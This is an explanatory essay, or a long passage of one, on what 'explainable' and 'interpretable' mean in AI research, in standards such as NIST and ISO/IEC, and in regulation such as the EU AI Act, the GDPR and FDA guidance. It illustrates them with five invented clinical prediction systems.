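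According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems easier for people to understand through effective explanations, and to draw on research into how people explain things to each other. It defined an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. System D's chart is an attempt at only the first of these.

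In DARPA's August 2016 briefing for research teams, David Gunning, who ran the program, said the explanations were meant for end users who depend on a system's recommendations and need to understand the reasons for them, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue. The briefing listed "interpretable models" as one of three ways to make a system explainable. The others were to modify neural networks so that they learned features that were easier to explain, and to experiment on a finished model from the outside and infer a simpler one.

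Gunning and Aha also held that measuring the quality of explanations requires experiments on people, which brought the program close to Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The program's researchers later ran studies with about 12,700 participants, around 10,800 of whom took part without supervision, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the program's managers and evaluator reviewed its results. They counted the careful user studies among its successes. They also reported that training a system to produce explanations could improve its predictions, although the program had started from the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The psychology team had been asked for a computer model of how people explain things, but this "proved to be a bridge too far", and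 the team produced diagrams and descriptions of the process instead. The program had planned to test all the systems on shared problems but used a variety of separate ones, which makes the results harder to compare. The review concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and that systems that adapt their explanations to a particular user were far beyond the technology of the time.

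*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 presentation by Matt Turek, who had taken over the program, reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. The slides give no effect sizes, so these findings are best read as the program's overall impression. In one of the studies, radiologists checked chest images for a collapsed lung, with example images to explain the system's decisions. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the model, but a doctor also needs to get the diagnosis right.

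### Two research communities

Two groups of researchers formed around the words "interpretable" and "explainable". In 2016, a workshop on "human interpretability" at a leading machine learning conference brought together people who mostly wanted models simple enough to read. The following year, Aha and others organized a workshop on "explainable AI" at a general artificial intelligence conference, where participants were more interested in dialogue, robots and psychology. The statistician Cynthia Rudin later turned the difference in wording into a dispute by urging people to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

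For a survey published in 2020, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus database for papers that used each term. Papers on "interpretable" AI appeared throughout the 2010s, while interest in "explainable" AI rose sharply only from 2017, the year DARPA's program began. The timing suggests that the program popularized the term, but neural networks were also becoming much more common in those years, which would have increased the demand for explanations anyway.

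The boundary between "interpretable" and "explainable" was never firm. The paper that introduced SHAP has "interpreting" in its title, while the paper that adapted SHAP to trees has "explainable". Molnar's textbook has "interpretable" in its title but devotes many chapters to post hoc methods. So a reader cannot tell from the word alone which kind of method a paper contains.

Some military researchers still use "explainable" in DARPA's sense. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes a project to build explainable models for tasks like flight planning, and says that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

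### Mechanistic interpretability

At AI companies, "interpretability" has come to mean the work researchers do to understand a trained model, rather than a property of models that are simple enough to read. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, popularized the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for attempts to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues, compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is a long string of machine instructions, into code that a person can read. The models studied this way are among the least interpretable in Breiman's sense.

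The intended readers are also specialists, the people who build and check models, whereas DARPA had wanted explanations for the people who use them. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal whether a model has dangerous tendencies before it is released. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that it had shifted from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to whatever helps make advanced AI safe.

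A medical example shows how different the two aims are. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described to a language model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. They asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested problems with her vision. To find out why, they built a partial copy of the model from internal patterns that are easier to recognize. They call these patterns "features", although elsewhere the word means a model's inputs. One set of patterns corresponded to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision. Neither the question nor the answer had named it. When the researchers suppressed those patterns in the original model, it suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder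 or bile ducts.

This answers the same question that a doctor could ask MYCIN by typing WHY, which is what the point of asking about a symptom is. It also comes with evidence that the pre-eclampsia patterns affected the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed several hours to make sense of the results, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

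## How do researchers define the terms, and where do they disagree?

Researchers have proposed many definitions of "interpretable" and "explainable" but have not agreed on any. Some contradict each other so directly that a model that is "interpretable but not explainable" by one paper's definitions is "explainable but not interpretable" by another's. Part of the disagreement is only about which word to use. The rest is about whether understanding depends on the model alone or also on the person trying to understand it.

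### Lipton's four kinds of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton noticed that papers often declared a model interpretable without saying what that meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. Lipton concluded that it was ill-defined and separated several ideas that it covered. Three are kinds of transparency, meaning that a person understands how the model works:

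- Simulatability concerns the entire model. A person can take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For a linear model, for instance, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution.

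The fourth idea, post hoc interpretability, covers useful information about a model, such as a written reason, a picture or a similar past case. This information may not show how the model works.

System A, the three-feature score, is simulatable, but System C, the ensemble of 500 trees, is not, because a person taking five seconds for each of its 5,000 tests would need about seven hours to reproduce one prediction. A single decision tree is harder to classify. If every path has ten tests, the tree can contain up to 1,023 tests, but a prediction for one patient uses only ten. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

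Decomposability can fail even in a small model, as Molnar's house-price example showed. In Lipton's medical example, a linear model predicts flu risk, and the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age and weak immunity.

Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable in itself, because a linear model with very many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. People aren't transparent in any of the three ways. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but the process that produced the diagnosis may differ from the one that produced the reasons, so a doctor offers only post hoc interpretability.

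Later writers adopted these terms but changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand how a model gets from an input to an output, rather than how it was trained. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes the same change while citing Lipton. A model can meet one definition and fail the other. Lipton's main example of a method without algorithmic transparency was deep learning, because nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. But if the developer publishes a neural network's weights, anyone can inspect every step from input to output, which seems to satisfy the newer definition.

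### Definitions that include a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from a dictionary and took interpretability to mean being able to explain something, or present it, "in understandable terms to a human". Many later papers repeat this definition, although Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think it settled much. They complained that researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it, and proposed three ways to measure it instead:

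- In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task. For example, laypeople see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output.
- In a functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody takes part, and researchers use a stand-in such as the number of features.

A stand-in measure is only as good as the earlier experiments that connect it to human understanding. System A would do very well on a count of features, but the count alone cannot show that nurses understand the score or make better decisions with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expected needs to differ with the task, the time available and the user's expertise. A clinician at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

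The computer scientist Tim Miller drew on research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He defined interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and used "explainability" to mean the same thing. An explanation is one way of giving an observer that understanding. Miller credited the definition to Biran and Cotton, but *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes them as asking whether people can understand a system's operations, which is a harder test. A nurse who uses System D, the ensemble with a SHAP chart, might learn that lactate pushed this patient's number up without understanding the operations of 500 trees.

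According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), Kim and colleagues defined interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's decisions. This definition doesn't require any knowledge of causes. A nurse who had seen thousands of System C's percentages, but none of its trees, might learn to guess the next one quite well. System C would then be interpretable to that nurse.

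Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, as the details and reasons a model provides to make its workings "clear or easy to understand" to that audience. They describe interpretability as passive, because it is the extent to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, because it involves doing something to clarify the model. However, they blur this distinction by also defining interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active.

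Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an interpretation by how well the model predicts, how accurately the interpretation describes what the model has learned, and how relevant it is to its readers. An interpretation can meet the first two criteria and fail the third, for instance if a nurse treating a patient receives an accurate chart designed for the hospital manager.

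Medical researchers have added further terms. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* found literature reviews using at least seven words for roughly the same idea, including "comprehensibility" and "causability". In a 2022 manifesto on explainable AI in medicine, Carlo Combi and colleagues included interpretability, understandability, usability and usefulness in explainability. This makes explainability harder to achieve, because a clinician might understand a system and still not find it useful.

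### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable" most sharply. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form the developer has restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. For example, a developer might require the predicted risk never to fall as lactate rises. A black box is a model that is proprietary or too complicated for anyone to understand. An explanation, as most researchers now use the word, is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does.

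Rudin thinks "explanation" is a misleading name for a second model built to explain a black box, because the second model may use different features from the original. She would prefer "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Her wider argument is about which models people should use for important decisions, but her distinction between interpretable models and explained black boxes is essentially the one between built-in and post hoc explanations. She also says interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what helps in one field may not help in another. For example, using few features is a good sign in a model of tabular patient data but doesn't mean much in a model of photographs.

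In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accuse the field of treating different meanings of a word as if they were one. They say researchers confuse explaining something with making someone understand it. On one well-known philosophical account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. A long deduction is still a deduction, even if it is harder to follow than a short one. Erasmus and colleagues make the same point about three other philosophical accounts and conclude that complexity makes a neural network less understandable but never less explainable.

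By this reasoning, System C is fully explainable. Its 500 trees and the patient's 300 features together entail the answer of 11%, and someone could write out every step. Hardly anyone would read all the steps, so users need an interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. An interpretation may be approximate or exact, and may cover the whole model or a single case. The eight-row table for System A is an exact interpretation of its formula, because it contains the same information in a more familiar form.

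This separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. If every model is explainable, though, the term "explainable AI" doesn't distinguish one kind of AI from another. Ashby's "black box" had the same problem once he applied the term to bicycles.

Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues tried to write definitions that several disciplines could share in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022). They invited 18 experts to a public meeting in April 2021 and covered eight fields, including law, sociology, machine learning and healthcare research. They based their definition of "interpretable" on mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory that preserves all its theorems. They call an AI system interpretable if someone can "translate its working principles and outcomes in human-understandable language" and the system remains valid.

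The eight-row table for System A passes this test too. System D's chart fails a strict version of it, because nobody could work out the model's working principles from three bars. But Graziani and colleagues sometimes relax the definition to allow approximations, and many post hoc methods would then qualify. Their taxonomy also includes some field-specific meanings. In sociology, for example, interpretability has to establish trust between a person and a machine, which nobody could confirm by inspecting the model.

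### Where the definitions conflict

The most basic disagreement is whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean different things. Miller treats the words as synonyms, while Rudin distinguishes them. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a difference but then say they will use the words interchangeably. In the literature that Graziani and colleagues reviewed, more papers separated the words than equated them, but it isn't always clear which group a paper belongs to. In their introduction, Graziani and colleagues list Lipton among those who use the words interchangeably, but in their literature review they list him among those who distinguish them.

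Researchers who distinguish interpretability from explainability disagree about which is broader. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call explainability the broader concept, because people can explain a model that nobody designed to be interpretable. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, a paper on health law, treats interpretability as broader because it is the goal and explanations are tools for reaching it. The paper also gives the practical reason that computer scientists already use "interpretability" more often, so fewer of them would have to change their terminology.

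The most confusing disagreement is over which term covers knowledge of a model's internal mechanics. Rudin's readers would put it under "interpretable". *Explainable AI* (Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis, 2020) puts it under "explainable" and uses "interpretable" for models whose outputs make intuitive sense given their inputs. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) describes this usage but adopts roughly the opposite one for its own review.

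System D's chart connects the patient's lactate and breathing to the 11%, but nobody can follow the 500 trees. System D is therefore arguably interpretable but not explainable as Linardatos and colleagues use the words, and explainable but not interpretable as Rudin uses them. A clinician who reads one paper of each kind could come away with opposite beliefs about the same product.

Researchers also reverse which question each word answers. In *Explain To Decide*, interpretability answers "why?" and explainability answers "how?", meaning by what internal procedure. But Ebraheem and colleagues report that Gilpin and colleagues use explainability for "why" and interpretability for the internal processes. Some medical papers follow the first pattern. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Disease Prevention* links explainable AI to a system's core logic and mechanics, and says that neither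 explainability nor interpretability implies the other.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate how a model works, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding to existing scientific knowledge. Suppose a score like System A gave a large weight to the patient's bed number. Anyone could see what the model was doing, but no doctor could connect that weight to a known cause of deterioration, so the model would be interpretable but not explainable.

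Rudin warns against models that are explainable but not interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues hold that such models generally do not exist, because a person has to understand some part of a model before relating it to anything else. Unlike Rudin, they count partial and approximate understanding as interpretability, so the disagreement is about the definition and not really about any particular model.

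### How people in the field use the words

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues approached 94 experts on explaining language software and interviewed 15, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven said that people can use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its internals, and ten said that explainability is about a model's outputs and decisions, whatever happens inside.

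Seven and ten add up to more than the 15 participants, so at least two people must have called the words interchangeable and still given interpretability its own meaning. This suggests that some specialists know of a distinction but don't expect anyone to observe it. Participants from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. Most participants wanted common definitions, partly to help newcomers. The sample is small, and everyone in it worked on language software, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

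Papers from 2026 show little agreement on the terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January, calls interpretability ill-defined, as Lipton did ten years earlier. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from March, says that neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" has a formal definition and follows Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. In *GFGE*, from October, Zhong (2026) sorts existing work into three camps. The first holds that interpretable models are explainable by default, the second that explainable models are interpretable by default, and the third that the words are interchangeable.

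Zhong then proposed another pair of definitions, which apply to what people do rather than to models. Interpreting means making sense of something, and explaining means giving someone else an account intended to help them make sense of it. An analyst interprets System D's output and designs a chart to explain it, and a nurse then interprets the chart, perhaps differently from how the analyst intended. These definitions describe the situation well, and they imply that nobody can tell from the chart alone whether the explanation has worked.

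### Four definitions applied to the five systems

The table applies four of these definitions to the invented systems. The user is a nurse who has a calculator and sees only what is on the screen.

| System | Lipton: can the nurse simulate the model? | Rudin: what kind of model is it? | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: is it explainable to the nurse? | Erasmus and colleagues: is its output explainable? |
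|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (open score) | Yes | Interpretable model | Only if the nurse understands log-odds | Yes |
| B (secret score) | No | Black box (proprietary) | No | Yes |
| C (500 trees) | No | Black box (too complicated) | No | Yes |
| D (C with a chart) | No | Explained black box | Yes, if the chart is clear to the nurse | Yes |
| E (chatbot) | No | Black box (too complicated) | Yes, if the paragraph is clear to the nurse | Yes |

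System A is the only one that the nurse can simulate, but it may do worse than System D in the fourth column, because someone can work through a formula without finding it clear. A nurse who has never met log-odds could get 11% on a calculator without understanding why, and might find three labeled bars much easier to follow.

The label for System B depends on who is asking. The vendor has the weights and can simulate the model in a minute, but the nurse cannot. In Rudin's scheme, System B is a black box only because it is proprietary, since its score has the same simple form as System A's.

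Systems C and D contain the same model, so a definition based only on the model gives the same result for both. The chart therefore doesn't affect simulatability or whether an explanation of the output exists. It does matter to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who ask what reasons the audience receives. Rudin would count the chart as an explanation but still call the model a black box.

System E is the most troubling case. Under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' final definition, an explainable system must give details or reasons that make its functioning clear to an audience. A fluent paragraph could easily seem to do that, even if it had little to do with how the chatbot arrived at 11%. Earlier in the same paper, they associate explainability with an explanation that both accurately represents the system and is comprehensible. If accuracy is required, System E's label is in doubt, because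 nobody has shown that the paragraph matches the computation. The paragraph doesn't count under Rudin's scheme, because it doesn't come from a second model built to imitate the first.

Every entry in the last column is "yes" because Erasmus and colleagues don't require anyone to understand the explanation, or even to have it available. The vendor could explain System B's output from its four numbers, and the chatbot's output follows from its weights, the text it received, and any random choices made in producing the output.

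### Should there be one definition?

The argument for a fixed definition starts with the confusion caused by not having one. If a hospital asks for an "interpretable" model, the vendors of System A and System D could both claim to offer one and cite published papers in support. Researchers who test different properties under the same name can't compare their results or easily find each other's work. Rudin and colleagues complain in their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that papers titled "explainability" are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow "even for us". Graziani and colleagues add that lawyers and engineers who use one word for different things will misunderstand each other when they write rules.

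Pragmatists reply that no single property could define explainability, because an explanation is always for someone and for some purpose. In *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson propose that something is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purposes require. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs to know whether the 11% already reflects the patient's recent seizure, which can raise lactate. A manager checking whether the system still works needs to know whether its errors have increased since last year. System D's chart might help the nurse a little and the manager hardly at all, so we can't say whether System D is explainable without specifying the audience and the purpose.

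Erasmus and colleagues reject this kind of view. They accept that understanding depends on the audience, but say that explanation does not. Understanding something requires first having an explanation of it, but people can have an explanation they do not yet understand, as students often do. If an explanation had to be understood to count as one, it would be hard to describe what the student was struggling with. The pragmatists can answer that a hospital has no use for an explanation that none of its staff will ever understand. Both points seem right, because Erasmus and colleagues are describing what an explanation is, while the pragmatists are describing what people want when they ask for an explainable system.

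The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the search for definitions is worthwhile. As Erasmus and colleagues summarize her argument, the search encourages people to treat every problem with opaque systems as a lack of transparency, when other solutions may exist. For instance, a hospital that fears System C is inaccurate for older patients could check its predictions against those patients' outcomes. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's argument compelling but reply that people will keep using the terms, so clarifying them still helps.

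Nyrup and Robinson disagree with Lipton less than they seem to. They offer a single definition, but it leaves the audience and purpose to be filled in, and Lipton asks only that anyone who calls a model interpretable say which meaning they intend. A vendor could satisfy both by claiming that System D's chart helps ward nurses notice when a prediction rests on a faulty lactate reading. That claim is much more informative than "explainable", and a researcher could test it by giving nurses some cases with faulty readings. But the vendor would need a separate test for each audience and purpose, since a good result with nurses would not show that the chart worked for patients.

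## What do laws, regulators and standards mean by the terms?

Official texts on AI, like researchers, differ on what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean. But a rule's meaning is easier to determine than a definition's, because a rule requires someone to do something. Some official texts describe a property of the model, such as a readable structure. Most call for information, such as a description of the training data. Others call for user understanding, such as a nurse's ability to interpret the output. A vendor can check its own files to confirm that a manual describes the training data, but it has to study nurses to find out whether they can interpret the output.

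### NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST uses "transparency" to mean the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. "Explainability" refers to a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation, and "interpretability" to the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. NIST associates transparency with the question of what happened, explainability with how, and interpretability with why. NIST's usage is close to that of Linardatos and colleagues and roughly the reverse of Rudin's.

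The international standards bodies ISO and IEC put "why" under explainability instead. Their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that humans can understand. The technology trade association ITI (2022) uses nearly the same words. System D, the ensemble of 500 trees with a SHAP chart, seems to meet this definition, since its chart shows factors in a way that some people understand.

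In September 2025, ISO/IEC published a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which is also voluntary (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This test is harder to meet because the given audience must be able to understand the explanation. A chart that data scientists can read but ward nurses cannot would make System D explainable only to the data scientists.

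The specification also changes the definition of transparency. In the 2022 vocabulary, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to the relevant people, whereas the specification requires that the information be "communicated" to them. A vendor that posts a validation report on its website has made the report available, but may not have communicated it to the nurses who use the system.

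ISO/IEC also split "black box" into two terms. From a closed box, a user's software can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that the model's criteria and decision process are not in an intelligible form. System B, the three-feature score with secret weights, is closed but not opaque. System C, the 500 trees without a chart, is both, and publishing the trees would still leave it opaque.

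A late draft of the specification by ISO/IEC (2025) defines an interpretation as the result of a person understanding the reasons for a decision, but has no entry for "interpretability" on its own. The reasons can be a "rationale", which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a "justification", which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. An explanation expresses either one in a way that humans can understand. By these definitions, the paragraph from System E, the chatbot, could be an explanation even if it had nothing to do with how the chatbot arrived at 11%. A nurse who reads "explanation" in a product description would probably expect a rationale.

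### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. For the five invented systems, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps deployers interpret it.

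Article 13 does not support the claim, common in papers on clinical AI, that the Act makes explainable AI methods compulsory. It mentions neither SHAP nor any other method, and it does not require a model that people can read. The words "where applicable" suggest that the legislators expected some high-risk systems to offer no explanations of their outputs. The vendor of System C could try to comply by stating in a manual what event the 11% refers to, how often past patients with that score deteriorated, and for which patients the score is unreliable.

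The claim is wrong as it stands, but two parts of the Act give it some support. One of the recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties, associates transparency with "appropriate traceability and explainability". Article 14 requires providers to build systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. An authority might therefore decide that a bare percentage from 500 trees is not enough. The fault would then be that hospital staff could not interpret the output, and the vendor could choose how to fix it. Explanation methods may turn out to be a convenient way to comply.

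Vendors have little guidance in the meantime. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. These bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. TS 6254 is not a harmonised standard, so a system that follows it is not presumed to comply.

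Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital might explain how it decided while disclosing almost nothing about the model's internals. For example, it could answer that a low score placed the patient behind others in the queue, and that a nurse had checked the score against the patient's symptoms.

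Most medical AI falls outside Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but a system that predicts deterioration on a ward would normally be high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device. So a patient could invoke Article 86 if System C ranked them in an emergency department, but not if it scored them on a ward.

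The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which according to the National Law Review include medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so lawyers could argue about whether it has any effect before they start. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has mainly gained time.

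### "Meaningful information" about automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation in some cases. If an organization makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means.

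A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

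The Court began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words for "useful", while the Spanish and Polish versions use words that emphasize importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is understandable or that it has some value. The Court held that these meanings complement each other, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

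The Court of Justice concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organization must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, even if the process is complex. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Giving a patient all 5,000 tests behind a prediction from System C would be inadequate for the same reason.

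The Court suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which might work. A hospital could do this for System C without examining the model's internal workings. It would re-enter the patient's details with a normal lactate level and report that the risk came out at, say, 7% instead of 11%. System D, despite its explanation method, would still need this extra calculation, because the five points for lactate on its chart do not show how a lower lactate would change the result, although many people would think they did.

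The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) that an organization that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. So if the GDPR right applied, the vendor of System B could not refuse to discuss its weights just by calling them a trade secret.

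That right will often not apply in hospitals, because a doctor who considers a prediction along with other evidence is not making a solely automated decision. But the boundary is uncertain. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A ward that sent for a doctor only when the score passed a threshold might come close to this situation.

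### The FDA's test of independent review

US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result, and must support a health professional's decision rather than replace it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails any of these criteria counts as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective.

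In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January that does not bind vendors, the FDA explains how it reads the criteria. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, and how its developers built and validated it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data about the particular patient. The FDA expects clinicians to be told the basis for a recommendation even if the software is complex or proprietary.

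One of its examples closely resembles System C. A program reads a patient's record and suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its label covers its purpose, users and outputs. It still fails the fourth criterion, for three reasons:

- Clinicians cannot tell which information from the record it considers.
- They have too little detail about the training and validation data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.
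- They cannot see the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

A version of System C for non-urgent decisions would fail in the same way if it showed only a percentage. System D's chart would help identify the key variables, although it shows only three of 300 features. The FDA does not require a particular method for identifying key variables, but the vendor would still have to disclose the inputs and describe the data.

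The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device, however well the software explains its recommendations. It considers that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task, and that people over-rely on automated advice more when they must act quickly. It lists alarms for sepsis and alerts for deteriorating patients as devices. System A would therefore also be a device if its purpose were to warn nurses that a patient might deteriorate within hours, even though its three weights are on the screen and a nurse who had time could check the sum with a calculator.

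What counts as "urgent" therefore matters, and the FDA has not defined it clearly. Its guidance contrasts software that predicts future cardiovascular events, which it may leave unregulated, with software that predicts one in the next 24 hours, which it would regulate. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA moved the point about urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without saying when a decision counts as time-critical. Urgency does seem to belong under the fourth criterion, which concerns what a clinician can realistically review.

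### Information about the model

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued non-binding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They define explainability as the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand.

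On this account, a device can be fairly transparent without being explainable. The vendor of System C could disclose the system's purpose, its error rates and the patients it serves badly, and also say that nobody can usefully explain its logic. People who use "transparent" to mean that a model's workings are readable would find this usage odd.

A US rule on health records software takes a similar approach. In January 2024, ONC, the federal office that runs a certification program for such software, published new requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). They cover predictive tools, which learn relationships from training data, when developers supply them as part of certified products. The law firm Mintz explains in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers do not have to include such tools, but those that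 do must give users enough information to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

ONC calls the items of information "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several, including the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users must be able to open a plain-language version on the screen or through a link. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. The attributes describe the tool in general rather than its prediction for one patient. Systems C and D contain the same model, so their entries would be almost identical.

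ONC has since proposed dropping the requirement. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, including the one that contains the source attributes, often called a "model card". According to the law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026) responded in a February 2026 letter that compares the model card to a nutrition label.

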